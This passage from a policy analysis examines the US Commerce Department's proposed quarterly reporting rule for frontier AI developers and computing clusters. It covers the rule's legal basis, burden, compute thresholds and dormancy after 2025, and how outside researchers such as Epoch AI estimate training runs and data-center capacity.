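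Two groups have used FOIA to seek records on closely related subjects, but neither asked for the companies' answers. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) sued Commerce on 10 January 2024, 16 days before the survey. It wanted records of the legal authority for section 4.2 and emails to and from senior officials about AI and the DPA. The request covered records created up to the day Commerce began searching, so a search begun after the survey could have turned up emails about it. Commerce had refused to search the files of the officials responsible for section 4.2 unless the group supplied their names or job titles.

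The more recent attempt is Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), which the nonprofit sent to BIS and other agencies on 7 August. All six items it requests concern programs that the Trump administration created in 2026. Protect Democracy (2026) stated in a declaration filed in federal court on 1 September that one of those agencies, the Office of the National Cyber Director, had acknowledged its request on 17 August but had not committed to a date for producing records.

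### Why a single survey goes out of date

When Trump revoked Biden's order, the survey was almost a year old, and by December 2026 it was nearly three. Some answers age faster than others:

| Information | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|
| Planned training runs | The company starts, changes or abandons the run, usually within months |
| Red-team results | They remain true of the model that the company tested, but it retrains or replaces that model |
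| Protection of model weights | The company moves copies and changes its defenses, while attackers find new methods |
| Computing clusters | The location seldom changes, but the owner adds or replaces chips |

A company that entered the field after January 2024 would not appear in the answers. A single survey also cannot show a rate of change. Officials could learn from it that a company had 20,000 chips, but they would need a second report to know whether the company was doubling that number every six months or had stopped building.

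If BIS surveyed the same companies again, the old answers could still help it judge the new ones. It could compare the training runs the companies planned in early 2024 with the models they later trained, and see which companies' forecasts were reliable.

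## The proposed rule for quarterly reports

On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed requiring reports from AI developers every quarter, which would have let it compare their answers over time (89 Fed. Reg. 73612). The rule would have added 15 CFR 702.7 to BIS's industrial survey regulations. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) points out that under those regulations, nobody has to respond until BIS issues a survey. The proposal would have made reporting automatic, so even developers unknown to BIS would have had to report. BIS took public comments until 11 October 2024 (docket BIS-2024-0047) but never finalized the rule.

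### Who would have had to report

The proposal applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and any individual located in the United States. It covered the foreign branches of American organizations, so a developer could not have avoided reporting by training a model at its own branch abroad. BIS defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centers. A company incorporated in another country seems not to have been covered, even if it trained its model in an American data center, because being located in the United States was sufficient only for individuals. The American owner of the data center might still have had to report the cluster.

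Two activities triggered a report: conducting a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations, and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Both thresholds came from Biden's order, but BIS changed the definition of a cluster in several ways, according to the Federal Register text.

The proposed rule raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle, so network speed helps distinguish a training cluster from a warehouse of loosely connected machines. BIS gave no reason for the new figure. Large clusters of Nvidia's H100 chips commonly used 400 Gbit/s links, so the change would probably have exempted older or more general-purpose facilities while still covering the main AI clusters.

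BIS also dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center. It required only that they be "transitively connected", meaning that each machine can reach the others directly or through machines in between. A company that split 100,000 chips between two sites would have avoided reporting under the order. Under the proposal, the two sites could have counted as one cluster if a fast enough network joined them. The company could still have argued that the phrase "data center networking" implied one location.

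Two technical notes explained how to count operations. A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two, which matches the usual rule of thumb for estimating training computation. BIS also excluded "sparsity", a technique in which a chip skips calculations involving zeros. Sparsity lets manufacturers advertise speeds twice as high as most training achieves. But BIS still did not specify numerical precision, so it was unclear whether a cluster's owner should use the chips' 16-bit speed or their much higher 8-bit speed.

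Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which had a threshold of 10^23 operations, were to have a separate survey.

### The reporting calendar

Developers and cluster owners would have emailed BIS by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January each year. The email would only have had to identify reportable activities under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS found a submission incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to correct it, and another 14 each time the correction was still incomplete. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company would have had seven days and could have asked for more time, but BIS set no deadline for itself.

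The questions had to cover the subjects listed in the order, but BIS could add others. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked BIS to put less weight on whether a developer would "pause" its work, to recognize that outside evaluators seldom decide whether a model is fit for release, and to keep revising the performance benchmarks it collected (SIIA, 2024). These requests imply that the January survey had asked about all three subjects, and they hint at what the quarterly questions might have been.

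Suppose that the rule had been in force and that a developer decided in March to start a three-month training run on 10 August. The dates on which BIS writes to the developer are invented, and the deadlines follow from the proposal:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 April | The developer notifies BIS, because the run will start before the six-month window closes on 15 October |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
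| 31 May | The developer's answers are due |
| 10 June | BIS tells the developer that its submission is incomplete |
| 24 June | The corrected submission is due |
| 1 July | BIS asks the developer to clarify an answer |
| 8 July | The clarification is due |
| 15 July | The developer notifies BIS again, since the run is still planned |
| 10 August | Training starts |
| 15 October | The developer reports that the run is under way |
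| 10 November | Training ends |
| 15 January | The developer reports on the quarter in which the run ended |

The January entry relies on BIS's explanation of the rule, which covered activities during the past quarter. The regulatory text mentioned only current and planned activities, and BIS would have needed to fix this discrepancy.

If the developer planned no further large runs or clusters, it would then have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters, from 15 April of the second year to 15 October of the third. One three-month run would have led to 11 emails over two and a half years. Without these confirmations, BIS could not have distinguished a developer that had stopped training large models from one that had stopped reporting.

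In this example, officials would have had complete answers about the developer's plans and security a month before training began, but only because the developer made its decision in time for a notification date. If it had decided on 20 April and started training on 1 May, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could have finished a run of 10^26 operations by the end of May. The developer's next notification would not have been due until 15 July.

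Supporters of the rule wanted to close this gap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warned in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that quarterly notices could miss rapid breakthroughs and recommended that BIS be able to request reports in between. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, proposed that companies disclose unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them.

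The quarterly schedule would have worked less well for test results. If the developer in the example had released its model to the public in mid-December, after a month of testing, BIS might not have asked about the finished model until after the 15 January notification. The answers could then have arrived in late February, more than two months after the release.

### Whether the DPA reaches this far

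Opponents disputed the legal basis of the reports long before BIS published its proposal. In December 2023 Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent. He had used it to get information from AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023).

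Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told a House committee that the president had authority for many of the order's information-gathering projects, but that section 4.2 misused the act by imposing new obligations on private companies (Chilson, 2024, *Chilson Testimony*). At a House hearing, a member from South Carolina cited a letter in which the attorneys general of 20 states told the commerce secretary that the reporting system lacked legal authority. The member added that the country was not at war and that powers justified by the arrival of AI would have no natural end (U.S. House of Representatives transcript). After BIS published the proposed rule, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked the agency to withdraw it.

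Section 705 does not require a war, so the absence of one is a weak objection. The act also reaches well beyond munitions. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, notes that Congress has widened the definition of "national defense" over the years to include even energy production and space. BIS also cited a passage in the act that links the country's defense to the international competitiveness of its industry.

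Biden had also chosen one of the milder powers in the Defense Production Act. In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act in a dispute over an AI developer's safety guardrails. The Institute for Law & AI noted that Biden had relied on Title VII, which lets the government gather information, whereas Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, the core of the government's power to compel production.

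The objection that the reporting had no natural end is harder to answer. Section 705 expressly covers "industry studies", which normally end, but BIS proposed an "ongoing assessment" with no final date. BIS could have relied instead on the section's more general wording, which lets the president require reports that are necessary or appropriate to administer the act. It would then have had to connect each quarter's reports to something the government might do under the DPA, such as paying a company to expand production. BIS's argument about stimulating the industry made that connection. A court might have accepted that argument for the first year's reports but been less willing to accept it for the tenth year's.

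Recent Supreme Court decisions would have helped a challenger. An article from NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, describes a hypothetical lawsuit in which defense contractors try to stop a mobilization under the DPA. It gives them a strong case under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political importance. The article also discusses the end of *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But requiring quarterly emails from 15 companies is a much smaller step than mobilizing an economy for war, and section 705 explicitly mentions reports. BIS probably had enough authority to collect the information, though its authority to do so indefinitely was less certain.

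The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the quarterly reports in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and urged Congress to remove the doubt by authorizing them explicitly. If Congress had done so before January 2025, Trump could not have ended the reporting duty by revoking an executive order.

### Whether trade secrets would be safe

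Companies wanted more than BIS's promise of confidentiality under section 705(d). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, SIIA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) all raised the Freedom of Information Act, and CCIA asked BIS in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) to write into the rule that the reports were exempt. BIS could have said that it considered them exempt, but only Congress can create an exemption. The exemptions that probably protect the survey answers would have covered most of these reports too.

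Theft was a more serious danger than disclosure. With a full set of answers, BIS would have held in one place a description of how each leading American developer protected its model weights. It planned to receive the quarterly notifications by ordinary email. SIIA objected to emailing an encrypted attachment and then sending the password in a separate email, because an intruder who got into the inbox would find both. It suggested a secure portal, modeled on one that the government's cybersecurity agency uses for software suppliers, and an isolated system with strict limits on who could copy data out.

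The proposal required email only for notifications and for confirmations that a company had nothing to report. BIS would have specified later how companies should send detailed answers. Even a notification alone would have been valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, because it would have revealed that a company planned a very large training run within six months.

CCIA and SIIA also urged BIS to collect as little as possible. Chaudhry wanted much more, including the raw data from red-team tests, because an average can hide the rare result in which a model gives real help with a weapon. He also asked for anonymized profiles of the testers, so that officials could see whether a biologist or a generalist had judged a model safe. These details would have made the reports far more useful, but also more damaging if stolen. IAPS went further and suggested that BIS share safety-critical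 information with other organizations, perhaps as a clearing house, though Section 705(d) would have made that difficult.

### Whether the reports would burden innovation

BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies would have to report and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, the average would be about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. That is the minimum average, because the same total split among fewer companies means more hours each, such as 1,000 hours with five companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) incorrectly described 333 hours as the maximum per company.

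All three trade groups thought the estimate was too low. The Chamber said that a company would need input from the teams that run its computers, build and test its models, forecast customer demand and handle legal matters. It wanted annual reports. CCIA and SIIA would have accepted reports twice a year, and CCIA asked for 60 days rather than 30 to answer BIS's questions.

Even if reporting took much longer than BIS expected, it would have cost little compared with the training runs that triggered it. An H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. If reporting took ten times as long as BIS expected, or 3,330 hours, and each hour cost $200, the annual cost would be about $670,000, less than half a percent of the cost of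 one run. However, few people understand a frontier model, and their time is scarcer than money. The estimate also leaves out any effect on a company's willingness to write down its doubts about a model.

Less frequent reporting would have left gaps in what officials knew about planned runs. With a six-month look-ahead, an annual report filed on 15 April would have covered plans only up to 15 October. BIS would have learned of a run that took place entirely in the winter only after it was over. To close that gap, the Chamber's proposal would have needed a look-ahead of at least a year, and developers' plans are much less reliable that far out.

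Commenters also found gaps in the drafting. It was unclear whether the owner of a cluster had to describe it again every quarter after first reporting it. CCIA proposed letting the owner confirm only that the cluster was still operating. BIS had already said that companies with no changes could file a short notice, so the final rule could easily have settled this.

SIIA raised concerns about start-ups, and the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) raised concerns about open-source projects, whose contributors may not know who owns or possesses a model. The latter concern has little force, because informal groups of volunteers do not have $140 million for computing, and the proposed rule would have applied only to those conducting a run of more than 10^26 operations or holding a very large cluster.

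### Whether training computation is a good trigger

The Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology policy think tank, supported collecting data on the AI industry but thought BIS was wrong to focus on computation, since a model trained with a great deal of it may be harmless and a better-designed model trained with much less may be dangerous. The center proposed basing the thresholds on performance instead. It noted that the AI Safety Institute, which like BIS was part of the Commerce Department, had recommended assessing models by their abilities in its draft guidelines of July 2024.

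But a performance threshold could not have given officials advance notice of a training run. Developers can also manipulate performance results. SIIA, which did not advocate stricter reporting, warned BIS that the popular benchmarks were imperfect, open to gaming and likely to change. A developer close to a performance threshold could avoid crossing it by not running the relevant test.

The case against a computing threshold has become stronger since 2024 because developers increasingly improve models by means other than a single large training run.

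Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, was the easiest of these for BIS to handle. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and expressly included fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers. But the threshold applied to a "training run", and BIS did not explain when one run ends and another begins. A developer that used 0.8 × 10^26 operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10^26 to fine-tune it six months later would exceed the threshold only if the two counted as one run. CCIA complained that the definition was unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities. Both CCIA and SIIA recommended the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers.

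Distillation is harder to catch. A developer uses a large model to produce examples and trains a smaller one on them, which passes on much of the large model's ability with little computation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported doing this with about 800,000 examples made with its R1 model. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 47% for a base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take 6 × (3.2 × 10^10 parameters) × (8 × 10^9 tokens), or about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, which is roughly 1/65,000 of BIS's threshold.

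A training threshold does not count the computation used to run a model after it is trained. Many recent models answer difficult questions better when they write out long chains of working first. A model with 10^12 parameters uses about 2 × 10^12 operations for each token it writes, so 100,000 tokens of working take 2 × 10^17. A company could generate half a billion such answers, using as much computation as a reportable training run, without training anything. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in this computation would derail the use of training thresholds if companies used it mainly to serve users. He thought the effect was less predictable if they used it internally to produce training material for the next model. BIS's definition does not clearly cover that case either, since a model generating examples for another model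 is not itself learning.

The rest of the proposal made up for some of these weaknesses. The duty to report clusters would have applied to any facility with enough capacity for training, whatever its owner used it for, so BIS would have known where the largest concentrations of chips were even if they were used only for inference. Once a company had reported one large run, BIS could also have asked about its dual-use foundation models generally. The regulatory definition of such a model includes no computing threshold, which suggests that BIS could have asked about a small distilled model too. But BIS wrote elsewhere in the notice that it intended the requirements to apply to models that met its technical conditions.

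Like the Center for Data Innovation, Chaudhry observed that capable models needed less and less computation, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He wanted BIS to watch hardware more closely, with a registry of large groups of advanced chips, reports from chipmakers on big sales, and eventually features built into the chips to verify their location. Officials could then have checked developers' reports against their suppliers' reports. A registry would still not cover someone who distills a dangerous model on a few dozen chips.

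A computing threshold therefore works best as a way to alert officials to the biggest training runs, which only a handful of companies can afford and where new abilities often first appear. It is a poor way to list all the models that could do harm, and the list gets less complete as copying and extending those abilities gets cheaper.

### What happened to the proposal after the revocation

BIS's proposal is listed as RIN 0694-AJ55 in the Unified Agenda, which lists the rules federal agencies expect to work on. The fall 2024 edition placed it at the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The regulatory freeze of 20 January 2025 then kept it at that stage.

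The government did not publish the next edition, labeled spring 2025, until September of that year. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* reproduced the list, which still had the reporting rule at the same stage. The same heading included a plan to cancel the AI diffusion rule, so it covered final actions that removed regulations as well as ones that created them. The reporting rule's place on the list therefore does not mean that Trump's officials were about to impose quarterly reports.

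It also doesn't show that BIS planned to rescind the reporting rule. Unlike the entry for the diffusion rule, the one for quarterly reports does not begin with the word "Rescinding". The reporting rule had also never taken effect, so BIS could have withdrawn it without rescinding anything. BIS most likely carried the entry over from the previous edition without deciding what to do with it.

The government released the next edition on 3 July 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) explains that the edition separates active rules, on which agencies expect to act within a year, from long-term rules and those completed since the last edition. The center counts 29 completed BIS actions but does not list them. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists many of the rules in its *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, including several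 that Commerce had withdrawn, such as planned export controls on brain-computer interfaces. The firm does not list the AI reporting rule as either withdrawn or pending.

That omission is weak evidence, because the firm covers only rules that affect international trade. Its summary of the September 2025 edition, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, also left out the reporting rule, even though the rule was on that agenda.

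The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 gives a better idea of the rule's prospects. It named three priorities for BIS: replacing the AI diffusion rule, deciding which copper products should face tariffs, and easing export controls on drones. The department also expected BIS to amend the group of regulations that includes its industrial surveys, but the only example it gave was the copper tariffs.

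The Federal Register record is not conclusive. As of February 2026, the page *Docket No. 240905-0231* on FR Tracker, an unofficial site, listed only the original notice of September 2024 under the proposal's docket number. But that number begins with the date 5 September 2024, and BIS could have given a later notice a different number. An agency can also withdraw a proposal by marking it as withdrawn in the Unified Agenda, without publishing a separate notice.

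The proposal is therefore most likely dormant, though BIS may have withdrawn it quietly after September 2025. BIS has been slow to remove Biden's AI rules even after publicly rejecting them. The diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year after BIS announced its end, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). The quarterly reporting proposal is even easier to leave in place because it binds nobody.

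If BIS did withdraw the rule, it would need a new proposal, but if the rule is only dormant, BIS could in principle finish it using the comments from 2024. It would then have to rewrite its explanation of the rule and justify thresholds that date from 2023. Any substantial change, such as adding a performance test or a clear way to count fine-tuning, would probably require another round of public comment.

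## Training runs and clusters above the thresholds since January 2025

When BIS proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, virtually no model in use had passed the training threshold of 10^26 operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, four weeks after the revocation. It is the first model above the threshold in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Developers no longer have to report such runs to BIS, so the best available counts come from outsiders, above all Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that publishes databases of AI models and data centers.

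### Models above 10^26 operations

A table of training estimates by Epoch AI, which runs to September 2025, has three models above the threshold:

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

Both developers are American. The highest Chinese entry, Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus, is at about a third of the threshold. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were released within six weeks of the revocation, so their developers must have planned them and probably did most of the training while Biden's order was still in force.

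Three is a minimum, because the table leaves out models without an estimate. In a separate list of models above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 between 0.5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold. The list has no figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's o3.

In September 2026, 14 months after the release of Grok 4, Epoch AI still identified that model's training run as the largest known. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If that trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest runs of December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 operations, or 50 times the threshold. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 operations for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Developers have probably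 carried out larger runs than Grok 4's without publishing enough for a firm estimate.

Some developers also trained on a smaller scale than the trend implied. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a long run.

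In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast about 10 models above the threshold by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80 across its scenarios. The low end looks plausible for December 2026, but outsiders cannot identify the ten models. Epoch AI counts a model and its fine-tuned descendants once, whereas BIS's definition of training included fine-tuning, so BIS might have received reports on more runs than the forecast covers.

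### Clusters above 10^20 operations per second

Outsiders can count clusters more easily because data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI publishes a dated estimate of computing power for each large site, expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. It uses the chips' 8-bit speed, which for an H100 is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. At that speed the threshold of 10^20 is equivalent to about 50,500 H100s. At 16-bit speed it is equivalent to about 101,000. Neither Biden nor BIS specified a speed, and the choice makes a large difference to the number of American sites above the threshold in Epoch AI's timelines:

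| Date | Sites above the threshold at 8-bit speed | Sites above the threshold at 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 6 | None, with Colossus 1 almost exactly on the line |
| 31 December 2025 | 20 | 11 |
| 15 June 2026 | 32 | 24 |

By June 2026 at least eight companies owned the chips at these sites: Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). That fits BIS's 2024 estimate that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

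The counts are approximate. Epoch AI expects its figure for a typical site to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value 80% of the time, and its date to be within six months. In June 2026, eight sites were within that factor of the 8-bit line, four above it and four below. The database focuses on data centers that opened in 2024 or later, so it misses some older ones. A site is also not always a cluster as BIS defines it, because its owner may divide the machines among several customers or not connect all of them with fast enough links.

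None of the five largest sites was above the threshold at the revocation. The figures in the last column convert a late November 2026 ranking by Epoch AI into 8-bit operations per second:

| Data center | Chip owner | First estimated above the threshold | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | October 2025 | 2.9 × 10^21 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | September 2025 | 2.0 × 10^21 |
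| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | June 2025 | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | October 2025 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | October 2025 | 1.5 × 10^21 |

The smallest of these is about 15 times the threshold. The size of the largest site has doubled roughly every seven months since August 2024.

### How outsiders estimate a training run

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can apply the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B this way. Without those figures, it can work from the hardware instead:

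operations = chips × speed per chip × utilization × training time

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that they achieve. Epoch AI based its Grok 3 estimate on the available hardware, the training time, and statements by xAI and Musk.

Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center in Memphis, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s from September 2024. A simplified version of the calculation assumes that xAI used all of them for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) at 16-bit speed, about 10^15 operations per second each, with 40% utilization. The result is 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's table.

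The utilization and the 100 days are assumptions. The total falls to 1.6 × 10^26 with 30% utilization and 60 days, and rises to 6.5 × 10^26 with 50% utilization and 150 days. Both totals are above the threshold, so it is fairly safe to conclude that xAI would have had to report Grok 3.

Whether GPT-4.5 crossed the reporting threshold is much less certain. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations gives a figure of 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, while the later table gives 2.1 × 10^26. An outsider using the first figure would have concluded that OpenAI had nothing to report, but OpenAI would have known from its own records whether it did.

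The lower figure appears to come from benchmark scores, which Epoch AI falls back on when a developer discloses too little. Researchers fit a curve to the scores of models whose training computation is known, then use it to estimate the computation behind the unknown model's score. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose computation it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which improve their scores by doing more computation while they answer. These include o1 and many of the frontier models released since.

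A company's remarks about cost help only a little in estimating training compute. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From that, Epoch AI estimated that the training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations, and the upper end of that range is exactly at the threshold.

Epoch AI labels each training compute estimate in its database of large models by its likely error, which is a factor of 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 30 for "Speculative". A speculative estimate of 10^26 therefore represents a range of about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, which is of little use for deciding whether a model passed a legal threshold.

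The inputs for estimating training compute are getting scarcer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and training dataset sizes. Data on utilization is even scarcer. In one analysis of what drives the growth in training compute, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models, and it could use 38 frontier language models released after 2020 to study the length of training runs.

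### How outsiders measure a data center

Colossus 2 is an unusually well-documented site, because its owner filed papers to sell shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes the chip counts from SpaceX's S-1, the registration document that American companies file before a share offering:

| Date at which Epoch AI places each stage | Chips added | Power for their servers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 110,000 Nvidia GB200s | 210 MW |
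| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW |
| June 2026 | At least 220,000 GB300s | Over 400 MW |

That makes 440,000 chips. Each can perform about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, for a total of 2.2 × 10^21, or 22 times the cluster threshold. At 16-bit speed, the total would be 11 times the threshold.

Based on the chip counts, the servers need about 830 MW, which Epoch AI multiplies by 1.14 to allow for other computing equipment, giving 946 MW. Epoch AI checked this figure using satellite images of the cooling units and gas turbines. It calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of computing equipment and the turbines about 900 MW, both within about 10% of 946 MW. SpaceXAI has since expanded the site, which is why the November ranking has a higher total.

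Most owners do not publish chip counts, so Epoch AI has to work in the opposite direction, from the building to the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps:

1. Researchers find a site through news reports, company announcements or satellite images of cleared land. Rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish a data center from a warehouse.
2. They count the cooling units and measure the fans, then use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so this gives the power of the equipment inside.
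3. They compare the result with public permits. Owners normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application often lists their number and size.
4. They infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, and divide the power by what each chip and its share of the server need.

At Google's site in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which works out to about 212 MW. But the method can fail badly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers at first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious external cooling equipment to count.

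Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives a four-in-five chance that a power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These estimates are much more accurate than most estimates of training runs. The database started with 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It now has 99 sites in several countries and covers an estimated 46%, although the true share could be from 30% to 79%.

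### What public evidence leaves out

Public evidence on the location and size of clusters is arguably better than the quarterly reports would have been. BIS planned to ask about the next six months, while Epoch AI's projections extend to 2028. SpaceX has discussed its plans with investors in similar detail. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports that the company had 1.4 GW of computing capacity and expected more than 2 GW by the end of the year. Musk said capacity should be closer to 10 GW than 5 GW by the end of 2027.

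A company's hardware has become a poor guide to its plans for training runs. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, which it reported as electrical power. From those figures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations would have taken the entire 2023 fleet 28 days and the entire 2025 fleet 41 hours. In practice OpenAI uses much of its capacity to serve customers, but it could now fit a reportable run into a small part of its fleet without building anything visible in satellite images.

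The public learns almost nothing about training runs that never lead to a release. Epoch AI's model database includes only publicly known models, and Epoch AI usually adds them some time after training has finished. Developers sometimes choose to disclose a model earlier. In April 2025, for example, Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth while still training it, and disclosed enough for Epoch AI to estimate the computation at 5.2 × 10^25 operations. But a developer that abandons a disappointing run, or keeps a successful model for its own researchers, has no need to tell anyone.

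Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of a data center owned by SpaceXAI, a competitor. The public does not know whether the site holds the weights of Anthropic's most capable models, who can access them, or how Anthropic protects them. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required developers to report such facts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use hardware remotely through cloud services, so its location does not determine who benefits from it.

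The public sees red-team results only if a developer publishes them, usually when it releases the model or later. Developers may share more with government testers, but only by agreement.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is an example of what outsiders could learn about a strong model before its release. On 11 March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at an event that the company was using the Abilene site to train what he hoped would be the best model in the world. On 24 March, a press report said that a model code-named Spud had recently finished pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

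News reports revealed about six weeks in advance that an important model was coming and where OpenAI was training it, but not what the model was. One outside analyst first argued from the timing and price that GPT-5.5 and Spud were probably different models, and suspected that Spud was much larger, but later concluded that they were the same. The amount of computation used in training is still a guess, and according to the LessWrong post, GPT-5.5 may have used about as much as Mythos 5.

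If BIS's rule had been in force, OpenAI would have had to notify BIS by 15 January, provided the run passed the threshold and the company had planned it by mid-January. BIS could then have learned how large the run was and how the weights were protected before Altman spoke. It could also have asked about any tests on early versions, though the results for the finished model might not have arrived until after the release.

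### Whether officials could rely on public sources

The government arguably does not need compulsory reports. Only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and officials know who they are. The largest clusters are visible from space. Publicly traded companies have to describe their business accurately, and local permits disclose many details that developers might not volunteer. Federal agencies can add intelligence and satellite images. BIS itself cited Epoch AI's analysis in 2024. Using public sources also costs developers nothing and does not require BIS to store trade secrets that could be stolen.

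This argument is strong for clusters. If BIS had wanted only a list of large American data centers, it could have started with Epoch AI's database and asked a few owners for corrections.

Outside evidence about the models is weak. The most useful facts about a training run are its purpose, its timing, the security around it and what the tests found, and none of these can be observed from outside the company. American law restricts intelligence agencies' surveillance of American companies, so the agencies are not a good substitute for federal reporting. The figures outsiders have depend heavily on what each company chooses to disclose. Epoch AI could estimate Grok 3's training compute with some confidence because Musk talked about his hardware, but it had much less information about Claude Opus 4.

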